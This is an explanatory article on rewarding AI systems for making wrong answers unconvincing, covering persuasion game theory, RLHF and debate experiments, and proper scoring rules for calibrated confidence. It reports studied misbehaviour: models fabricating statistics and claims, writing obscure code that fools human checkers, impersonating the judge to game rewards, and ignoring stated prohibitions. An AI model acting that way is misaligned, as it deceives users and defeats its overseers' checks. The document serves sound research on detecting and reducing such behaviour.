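# Incentives for AI systems to make wrong answers look unconvincing, and what can go wrong

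## What does it mean to reward an AI for making wrong answers look unconvincing?

Some training schemes reward an AI system based on both whether its answer is right and whether the reader believes it. The reward is highest when the reader believes a right answer or doubts a wrong one. The idea belongs to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. The tools for studying such schemes come mostly from economics, where economists have written extensively about what an informed party will tell an uninformed one when the two want different things.

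Developers usually reward a model for only one of two things, being correct or looking convincing. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers reward correct answers. For most other work, they ask people, or models standing in for people, to rate the answers, and they reward high ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ratings depend on how good an answer looks, so a model can raise its reward by getting better at convincing people when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) calls this outcome "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

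Language models are already good at convincing people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The paper attributes this advantage to how quickly the systems produce large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. This advantage doesn't obviously favour true conclusions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that language models can powerfully promote both truth and falsehood.

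### The game and its payments

The simplest model has one question, one AI and one judge. The AI gives an answer that is right with probability p, and the AI knows p. It then chooses a presentation, meaning the wording, the tone and how much reasoning to show. The judge, a person or another model, reads the presentation without knowing the correct answer and assigns a probability v that the answer is right. We call v the convincingness of the presentation. Finally, someone who has the correct answer (the ground truth) gives the AI a reward of f(v) if its answer was right and g(v) if it was wrong.

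The developer uses a judge despite having an answer key because the key covers only the training questions. The developer hopes the habits the AI learns on those questions will carry over to questions where nobody has a key and a reader can judge an answer only by its presentation.

When the AI settles on a presentation, its expected reward is

p · f(v) + (1 − p) · g(v).

Different choices of f and g give very different schemes. The table shows three of them for the extreme cases, where the judge fully believes the answer (v = 1) or fully doubts it (v = 0).

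| Outcome | Correctness only: f = 1, g = 0 | Convincingness only: f = v, g = v | Combined: f = v, g = 1 − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and believed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right and doubted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and believed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and doubted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If an AI has a 0.7 chance of being right and its presentation leaves the judge's confidence at 0.8, rewarding correctness alone gives it 0.7 on average, and rewarding convincingness alone gives it 0.8. The combined scheme gives it an average of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and is the only one of the three that depends on both numbers. Whether the AI does best by leaving the judge's confidence at exactly 0.7 depends on the shapes of f and g. The theory of proper scoring rules (rewards that are highest on average when one states one's true probability) covers this question.

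The combined column treats its two bad outcomes as equally bad, but a designer can treat one as worse. For example, *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) ranks a wrong answer that the listener accepts below a right answer that the listener rejects. Prover-verifier games, which train one model to write solutions for another to check, can assign rewards in a similar way.

Another variant sets g(v) = −v, so the penalty for a wrong answer equals the judge's belief in it, and is zero if the judge gives it no credit. For a fixed p, the two versions favour the same presentation, because their expected rewards differ by 1 − p, which does not depend on v. But with g(v) = 1 − v, a wrong answer that the judge completely disbelieves gets the same reward as a correct answer that the judge completely believes, which matters if the AI can influence whether its answer is correct.

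### How a judge updates

So far v is just a number that the presentation produces. Its value depends on how the judge reasons, and the standard for reasoning well here is Bayes' rule.

Suppose an AI has answered 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. It used a firm tone in 54 of the 60 right answers and in 12 of the 40 wrong ones, and it hedged in the rest. A judge who knows these figures starts from a belief of 0.6, the prior. On meeting a firm answer, the judge asks what share of firm answers are right:

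v = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

For a hedged answer the count is 6 right out of 34, so v falls to about 0.18.

The tone changes this judge's belief only because the AI uses it at different rates for right and wrong answers. If the AI used a firm tone in all 100 answers, the tone would carry no information and v would stay at 0.6. The judge's beliefs also average to the prior of 0.6, with 66 answers at 0.82 and 34 at 0.18. An AI therefore cannot make a Bayesian judge more trusting on average. It can only make some answers more credible by making others less credible.

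### Three assumptions about judge and AI

Results about these games depend heavily on what the judge knows and whether the AI can depart from its usual practice. Three cases cover most of the theory.

The first is a credulous judge, whose reactions are fixed. Suppose the judge above has learned to put 0.82 on firm answers and 0.18 on hedged ones, and never revises those figures. An AI rewarded for high v can then choose which of the two values it gets. If it always sounds firm, it gets 0.82 on all 100 answers, including the 40 wrong ones. A language model judge with frozen weights comes close to this.

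An AI may have few values of v to choose from, though. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI models, includes an experiment close to the combined scheme, but with one model answering and another persuading. The researchers froze the model that solved the problems and trained only a critic, which was rewarded for convincing a model judge of the correct verdict on each solution. The critic learned to increase its reward, but slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give a clean learning signal, or too unlikely to change its first assessment, and they left the cause to future work. So even if a judge's reactions are fixed, an AI can't necessarily move its assessment wherever it likes, and conclusions that assume a model can choose v freely probably overstate what it can do early in training.

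The second case pairs a Bayesian judge with a committed AI. The judge knows the AI's presentation policy (here, firm in 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones), and the AI cannot depart from it for a particular question. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. A developer could create the commitment by freezing a model and publishing how often its firm answers turn out to be right. The only strategic choice is then which rates to set, given that the judge will discount for them.

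The example doesn't work without the commitment. If the AI's reward rises with v, it has a strong incentive to state its 34 hedged answers firmly, because a firm tone would raise v from 0.18 to 0.82 for each of them. A Bayesian judge anticipates this and ignores tone. This third case, with a Bayesian judge and an uncommitted AI, is cheap talk, meaning that sending a message carries no penalty in itself, nobody can verify the message and no promise binds the sender. How much information reaches the judge depends on how far the AI's interests diverge from the judge's.

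Real readers fall somewhere in between. A newcomer to a chatbot is probably close to credulous. A company that has a year of logs and has audited the errors knows roughly what the policy is, at least until the developer releases a new model.

### Three ways to look unconvincing

In all three cases, the presentation is a means of producing a number. But an answer can get a low v in different ways. Suppose an AI is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050, and it answers 5,000.

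The AI might sound unsure, for example by writing that the sum is around 5,000 but that the reader shouldn't rely on this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that, besides explicit hedges like this one, tone and amount of detail signal confidence.

The answer might instead be two pages of undefined symbols and half-finished substitutions, with the figure 5,000 at the bottom. The judge cannot follow it and gives it little credit.

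A wrong answer might instead make its flaw easy to see. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, it might pair 1 with 99, 2 with 98, and so on up to 49 with 51. That gives 49 pairs worth 100 each, and adding the number 100 itself brings the total to 5,000. Anyone who follows the pairing can notice that 50 has no partner and was left out.

If each version leaves the judge at v = 0.1, the combined scheme gives each a reward of 0.9. No adjustment to g will make the rewards differ, because the formula takes only v from the presentation. A developer who wants a particular version has to measure something else, such as whether the judge can point to the error.

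These answers differ greatly in how much they help the reader. The hedged answer conveys how confident the AI is but gives no reason, so it is useful only if the AI is honest about its own confidence. The murky one tells the reader nothing about the sum, and a habit of writing unclearly would be harmful if the AI carried it over to questions without an answer key. The open version lets the judge find the mistake, add the missing 50 and get the right total. It is also the only one that would help a reader who didn't know how far to trust the AI. People who like the idea of unconvincing wrong answers mostly seem to be picturing this version, but the reward does not require it.

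### A proposal from the Effective Altruism Forum

Michael Dickens, who writes the blog Philosophical Multicore, sketched one such scheme in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Dickens thinks developers should pause frontier AI and presents the scheme as planning in case they don't. The concern is that a superintelligent AI could share human aims and argue better than anyone alive but still be mistaken, and people might follow it and permanently take the wrong path. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) calls dangers of this kind post-alignment risks, meaning catastrophic risks that would remain even after someone had worked out how to give AI the right goals.

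Moral philosophy is the troubling case because nobody has a clean way to tell whether a philosophical argument is correct. A developer who wanted a model to do better philosophy might ask professional philosophers to grade its arguments, but would end up with arguments that sound good to philosophers. In *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* (April 2026), Dickens looked for a way around this problem using formal proofs. These typically start from axioms that seem reasonable and derive a conclusion that many people dislike. Dickens wrote one about a charity evaluator in *GiveWell's Charity Recommendations Require Taking a Controversial Stance on Population Ethics* (2016). But such a proof only shows that one must give up an axiom or accept the conclusion, without settling which, and many philosophical questions cannot be addressed by proof at all.

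The forum post therefore sketches a rule that trains the model on human feedback as usual, but turns the reward for approval into a penalty when people approved of an argument and someone can prove them wrong. In the notation above, f(v) = v and g(v) = −v wherever a proof is available. Without a proof, the rule read literally leaves the ordinary reward for approval in place, so the model earns v whether it is right or wrong.

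Let c be the share of the model's wrong arguments that someone can prove wrong, and suppose the model cannot tell in advance which ones those are. Its average reward for a wrong argument is then (1 − c)v − cv = (1 − 2c)v. If c is below one half, the model still gains on average by making its errors persuasive. A heavier penalty can fix this, but with c at 0.1 the penalty has to be more than nine times the size of the reward. If the model can tell which of its errors are provable, no penalty is large enough, because the model can argue badly for those and well for the rest. A model that can do philosophy can presumably tell many of them apart, since it can distinguish a theorem from a claim about what makes a life go well.

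So the scheme depends on how the model generalizes from provable questions to others. Dickens mentions emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts behaving badly in many. A tendency to avoid persuasive errors might similarly spread from logic to ethics. But the model could equally learn to argue poorly for everything, including true conclusions. Some ways of misleading people may also be unique to philosophy, in which case training on other subjects would never reveal them.

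Dickens says it is unclear whether the method would lower or raise risk on balance, and expects it to fail anyway, for the same reasons that reinforcement learning probably cannot prevent misalignment in general. Dickens's argument for the method is that it departs from current practice, which makes models disproportionately good at sounding persuasive.

Dickens also wants an AI that really is bad at arguing for falsehoods, and suspects that training might produce one that only pretends to be, to collect the reward. The combined scheme gives good grounds for this suspicion. To do well under it, an AI has to raise v when it is right and lower v when it is wrong, and doing both reliably takes a fine sense of what persuades the judge. Training could easily sharpen that sense. The AI would then still be fully able to make wrong answers convincing, and would hold back only as long as someone with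 the answer key rewarded it for doing so.

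## What happens when an AI is rewarded for being convincing, right or wrong?

The combined scheme is an alternative to rewarding an AI only for being convincing. When only convincingness is rewarded, the AI's expected reward doesn't depend directly on its chance of being right. Being right still raises the reward if it makes the judge more likely to believe the answer. But anything else that persuades the judge equally well raises the reward just as much, and training tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn.

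### Why approval and accuracy come apart

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts or rejects each one. If the judge accepts a share R of the right answers and a share W of the wrong ones, the model's approval rate is (R + W)/2. The judge's accuracy, meaning how often the judge accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, is 1/2 + (R − W)/2. Raising R therefore increases both approval and accuracy, but raising W increases approval and reduces accuracy.

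The table shows what happens when a model learns a new persuasive device, such as a more confident tone. The figures are invented.

| | R | W | Approval | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Device works equally well for right and wrong answers | 95% | 55% | 75% | 70% |
| Device works better for wrong answers | 90% | 65% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| Device works only for right answers | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 77.5% |

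All three devices raise approval, so a reward for approval encourages all of them. But if a device is as easy to use for a false claim as for a true one, and equally persuasive for both, it doesn't help the judge tell which claims are true. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) make this point about repetition and baseless claims in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. A device can also easily add more credibility to wrong answers than to right ones, because right answers are often believable already and have less to gain.

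A Bayesian judge would discount such devices, but the experiments below mostly use judges who adapt little or not at all. These judges are either frozen models or people with few chances to learn a particular model's tendencies.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured the effect on people. The researchers trained two small language models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

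Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading questions, they tried two versions of a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. They then paid people to judge the answers the models gave, before and after training, to 250 questions per task. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

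| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

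Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In programming, approvals and judging errors rose by almost the same amount, which implies that nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs.

The trained reading model invented statistics and quoted selectively, and it stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong option. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on running their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test.

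The researchers also trained models on correctness alone. Those models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading questions, however, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and left many judges unsure.

### The case against that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and argued that major bugs may account for much of the result. The training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens (word fragments), although the average story was around 5,000 tokens long. Using GPT-4o to check, they estimated that more than 86% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The model being trained therefore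 had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, having originally stayed near 50%. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the decline in accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompts.

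The original researchers replied that they had meant the supervision to be flawed, since real raters rarely have time to check a long source either, and that many developers shorten inputs during training. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but a weaker defence of training the answering model on questions it mostly could not answer, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

The critics reran only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models stands. But on the reading task, it supports only the conclusion that a model will learn to persuade when it cannot find the right answer and its reward cannot detect one. The finding is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. When the story was available, answering correctly was apparently an easier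 way to earn the reward than making things up.

The evidence for the programming result is stronger. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to the evidence about how strongly that incentive operates in practice.

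### One adviser or two opponents

Another group of experiments varied how persuasive an AI was and measured how accurate its judge was. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared two arrangements, again using questions about long stories. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one of two answers, and the researchers assign it the wrong one half the time. In debate, two copies of the AI argue for opposite answers. In both, the judge cannot read the story but can see which quotations from it are genuine.

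The researchers made the AIs more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. A model judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. With strongly optimized arguments, human judges reached 88% accuracy in debate and 78% in consultancy, while model judges reached 76% and 54%.

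The arithmetic above suggests why. A consultant gains from anything that raises R or W. In a debate, a confident tone favours neither side if both can adopt it, so a debater needs something its opponent can't match. Genuine quotations can provide that advantage, because the story usually contains better ones for the right answer. Removing the quotations made judges less accurate under both arrangements, while removing the arguments and leaving only quotations made them more accurate.

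The human judges' mistakes fit this account. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence out of the adviser, which quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the rest. The most common problem in debates was that the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of the errors.

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when models are trained to persuade. The judge in the earlier work, GPT-4-Turbo, tended to agree with whoever was talking to it. A judge who accepts everything has R = W = 100% and an accuracy of 50%, so part of the earlier decline may have come from this tendency. To correct for it, Arnesen and colleagues first trained their judge on human judgments.

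Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to about 50%, with no clear effect on accuracy. This matches the row of the table where a device works equally well for right and wrong answers. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants appeared to quote less, and their second speech mostly repeated quotations from the first. What the debaters learned also worked on a different judge, but much of what the consultants learned did not, which suggests the consultants had found quirks of the judge they trained against.

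Rebuttal seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when they read consultants for both answers side by side, and 77% with full debate. The side-by-side consultants hadn't seen each other's cases, so most of the benefit came from letting the judge compare the two. Both studies also depend on a particular kind of advantage, access to a text the judge can't see. Stronger models might find arguments too tangled for a judge to settle, even with an opponent present.

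### Training only to shift beliefs

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn to do when persuasion is the whole objective, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small language model played the prosecutor and argued from a fixed list of evidence, while a larger model played the juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in that probability, regardless of whether the defendant was guilty.

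Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With a juror who started at a 0.1 probability of conviction, the 4-billion-parameter model raised that probability by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.86 afterwards. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Misrepresenting real evidence became more common, as did what the paper calls belief coercion, such as urging the juror to update its belief. Invented claims also increased in two settings that the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

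These tactics were among those most strongly associated with large shifts in belief, but so were some legitimate tactics, including appeals to logic. The reward did not depend on which kind of tactic was used, so training could reinforce both.

It is only partly right to say that the models learned to lie. Wei and colleagues gave the models fabricated claims from earlier trials and asked whether each was true. As training went on, the models accepted more of the same fabrications as fact, and they did worse when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. This is also a problem for the combined scheme, which relies on the AI having a good estimate of p. A model already trained heavily on persuasion may have a worse estimate.

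The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Instructions and examples.** Telling the model which tactics were unacceptable, or first training it on clean examples, reduced bad tactics at the start. The effect faded as training for persuasion continued. Some models noted in their reasoning that a tactic was prohibited and then used it.
- **Training to detect fabrications.** The models became almost perfect at recognizing invented claims, but used about as many bad tactics as before.
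- **A penalty for each bad tactic.** This cut bad tactics by more than half, and reduced coercion more than distortion. The models also gained much less persuasive power.

Combining the penalty with instructions and clean examples from a stronger model worked best. But the same model played the juror, assigned the penalties, and counted the bad tactics afterwards, so some of the measured improvement could come from prosecutors learning which bad tactics that model misses.

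### Adding an opponent during training

This kind of penalty requires a list of bad tactics. Debate training needs no such list and no answer key, because an opponent has a reason to point out whatever is wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

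When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add comments impersonating the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then trained the same model to play a critic as well. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes that favoured its solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver alone and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued. This probably matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

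The critic earns more when the judge doubts a solution, whether or not the solution is right. Debate is supposed to fix the same flaw in the solver's reward. Some critics learned to attack correct solutions despite instructions to confirm them. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed, according to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

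Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict removes the incentive to attack sound solutions, but a critic trained this way improved only slowly. In a companion test, the critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong itself, and did so accurately, so an inability to spot errors probably doesn't explain the slow improvement.

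## Which rewards make an AI sound exactly as sure as it is?

A reward that depends on the correct verdict removes the incentive to argue for falsehoods. Whether it also gives an AI a reason to express the right amount of doubt depends on the shapes of f and g. A credulous judge effectively lets the AI choose v, so the AI does best by choosing the v that maximizes p · f(v) + (1 − p) · g(v).

### Why the obvious reward produces false certainty

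Under the obvious scheme, f(v) = v and g(v) = −v, the expected reward is

p · v − (1 − p) · v = (2p − 1)v.

For a fixed p, the expected reward is a straight line in v, so if the line slopes, it is highest at one end. An AI that is 60% sure earns 0.2v, so it does best to present itself as certain, which earns 0.2, while an honest v of 0.6 earns only 0.12. An AI that is 40% sure earns −0.2v, so it does best at v = 0, presenting its answer as worthless despite the 40% chance that it is right. The judge learns only whether p is above or below one half, and can't distinguish an answer with a 51% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance.

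The combined scheme has the same flaw, since it favours the same v. A heavier penalty moves the cut-off, but the AI still never expresses intermediate confidence. If g(v) = −9v, for example, it presents its answer as certain whenever p is above 0.9 and as worthless whenever p is below 0.9.

### Rewards that peak at the truth

Curved rewards solve the problem. Let f(v) = 1 − (1 − v)² and g(v) = −v². Multiplying out the expected reward gives

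p(2v − v²) − (1 − p)v² = 2pv − v² = p² − (v − p)².

The last form shows that the AI loses the square of the distance between v and p, so it does best at v = p. An AI that is 60% sure earns 0.36 on average by showing exactly that, and 0.20 by appearing certain. Raising v from 0.99 to 1 now adds only 0.0001 if the answer is right but lowers the reward by about 0.02 if it is wrong, so the AI benefits only if it really is that sure.

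Statisticians call a reward scheme a proper scoring rule if, for every p, stating v = p earns at least as much on average as stating anything else. The rule is strictly proper if v = p is the only best choice. Rewarding correctness alone (f = 1, g = 0) is proper but not strictly proper, because every v earns the same average reward, p.

The squared-error rule is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for checking probabilistic weather forecasts. Leonard Savage wrote a general treatment of how to elicit a person's probabilities in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery's 2007 article is now a standard reference on the theory. Brier's own score, which has no reward for being right, is f(v) = −(1 − v)² and g(v) = −v² in the present notation. The best v is the same as in the version above, since adding a constant to f or g never changes it, but the constant does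 affect whether an AI can gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

The other well-known rule is logarithmic, with f(v) = ln v and g(v) = ln(1 − v). It is also strictly proper, but its penalties have no limit. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at v = 0.99 and 9.2 at v = 0.9999, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

### The slope condition

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a simple test for smooth reward schemes. A scheme can be proper only if, at every v between 0 and 1,

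f′(v)/(v − 1) = g′(v)/v,

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. To derive this, hold p fixed and differentiate the expected reward with respect to v, which gives p · f′(v) + (1 − p) · g′(v). At a smooth peak this slope is zero. Honesty requires the peak to lie at v = p whatever p is, so p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0 for every p. Moving the second term across gives p · f′(p) = (p − 1) · g′(p). Dividing both sides by p(p − 1) and writing v in place of p gives the condition.

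A slope of zero could also mark a minimum, so the theorem needs a condition on the sign of h(v), the common value of the two sides. The slope of the expected reward is (v − p) · h(v). If h is negative everywhere, the expected reward rises until v reaches p and falls afterwards, which makes the scheme strictly proper. Tan and colleagues also require f to start no lower than g, so that an AI never gains by being wrong.

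The linear scheme fails this test because its slopes are 1 and −1, so the two sides agree only at v = ½. For the Brier-based scheme, both sides equal −2 at every v. At v = 0.8, a small increase in convincingness must raise the reward for a right answer by a quarter as much as it lowers the reward for a wrong one, because an answer honestly rated 0.8 has four-to-one odds of being right.

A proper scheme can also be seen as a collection of bets. Suppose a bet with threshold t gains the AI 1 − t if its answer is right and loses it t if the answer is wrong. The bet's expected value is p − t, so the AI should accept it only when p is above t. Showing a confidence of v then amounts to accepting every bet with a threshold below v. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the accepted bets total v − v²/2 for a right answer and −v²/2 for a wrong one, exactly half the Brier-based rewards. An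 AI that overstates its confidence accepts bets it expects to lose on, and one that understates it turns down bets it expects to gain from.

Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a version of these bets in which quizzes state a threshold and base the penalty for wrong answers on it. Tan and colleagues build on this version and prove that every scheme that meets their theorem's conditions is, apart from constants, a weighted collection of such bets. The designer can choose the weight on each threshold v, which is −h(v).

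### Leaning towards too much or too little confidence

Every proper scheme has its peak at v = p, but the choice of weights still matters because trained models miss the peak, and the weights determine how much each kind of miss reduces the reward. More weight on high thresholds increases the penalty for overstatement, and more weight on low thresholds makes the penalty for understatement relatively larger.

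Tan and colleagues arranged a family of schemes in this way and used them to train three small language models on mathematics problems and questions about short texts. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The first two columns of figures below apply their formulas to an AI with p = 0.7 that shows 0.9 or 0.5 instead. The other columns give average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for their 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the BigMath problems. Positive figures there mean overconfidence.

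| Scheme | Cost of showing 0.9 | Cost of showing 0.5 | All problems | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +32 | +4 | +66 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18 | −6 | +49 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +4 | −15 | +29 |
| Brier-based | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2 | −9 | +19 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4 | −12 | +11 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +1 | −10 | +17 |

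Overconfidence falls from the top of the table to the bottom, though not at every step. Tan and colleagues found similar trends on other datasets and models. They attribute one exception, a Qwen 3 model on harder mathematics, to badly formatted answers.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lean's direction, because penalties on both sides are much higher at the bottom of the table than at the top. Part of the improvement probably comes from stronger penalties for any miscalibration. The overall averages also understate the miscalibration. The Brier-based model was only 2 points overconfident overall because its underconfidence on easy problems offset its large overconfidence on hard ones. A reader who used its stated confidence to decide which answers to check would check too few of the hard ones.

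Accuracy on BigMath stayed near 67% under every scheme in the table. On the harder DeepMath problems, it was 42% when the reward was for correctness alone and 26% with the Brier-log hybrid. Tan and colleagues suggest that the heavier penalties push an initially overconfident model towards low-confidence responses. Those responses are less often right, which leaves fewer correct examples to learn from.

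### Training for correctness and calibration together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Brier-based scheme, which takes the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence. They prove that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true chance of being right.

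They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The model reasoned about the question, answered it, analysed its own uncertainty and then stated how confident it was.

The table compares this model with the untrained one and with a model trained on correctness alone. For one comparison, the researchers trained another model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, grouped by confidence.

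| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance level, after training on correctness alone. Low calibration error doesn't guarantee this, because a model could achieve it by stating its average accuracy for every answer.

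The gains shrank on unfamiliar material. An error of 0.21 is about half that of the untrained model, but it still means stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. On other datasets, when the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them tended to add up to more than 100%. In a separate run on mathematics, the Brier term cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. That only matched the separate confidence model, which was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

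Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. When the correctness-only model analysed its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its HotpotQA calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### When the incentive is right but training falls short

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Damani and colleagues' reward as the correct incentive for calibration, but not a guarantee of it. Follow-up experiments by Lee and Lee in *RL-ARC* (2026), which repeated the method on mathematics with three models, support this distinction. All three had lower calibration error than when trained on correctness alone. The error fell from 0.40 to 0.22 on Qwen 2.5 and from 0.32 to 0.16 on Qwen 3, but only from 0.35 to 0.29 on a Llama model, whose accuracy also dropped from 59.5%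 to 52.1%. In theory, the Brier term does not lower accuracy at the optimum, so a loss of this size suggests that training did not reach it.

Lee and Lee's own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The method penalizes a gap between the two when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on the Llama model and reduced calibration error to 0.25.

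*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward. In the longest, average stated confidence barely moved, staying between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The result shows that calibration doesn't appear automatically. Because the researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, it doesn't show that the method fails on larger models.

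Part of the reason may be that the Brier rule is so flat near its peak that a moderately overconfident model gains little by lowering its stated confidence. A model that is right 76% of the time and always states 0.92 scores only 0.16², or about 0.026, less per answer on average than if it always stated 0.76. By contrast, turning a wrong answer into a right one at a stated confidence of 0.92 gains 1.84. The noise of training could easily hide the 0.026 difference.

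The training algorithm can also weaken the incentive. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several responses to a question and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, point out that if a group contains only two different rewards, the division cancels the size of the gap between them. Suppose six of eight responses are right and earn 1. Whether the two wrong ones lose 1 or 9, GRPO gives the right ones a score of about 0.58 and the wrong ones about −1.73, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

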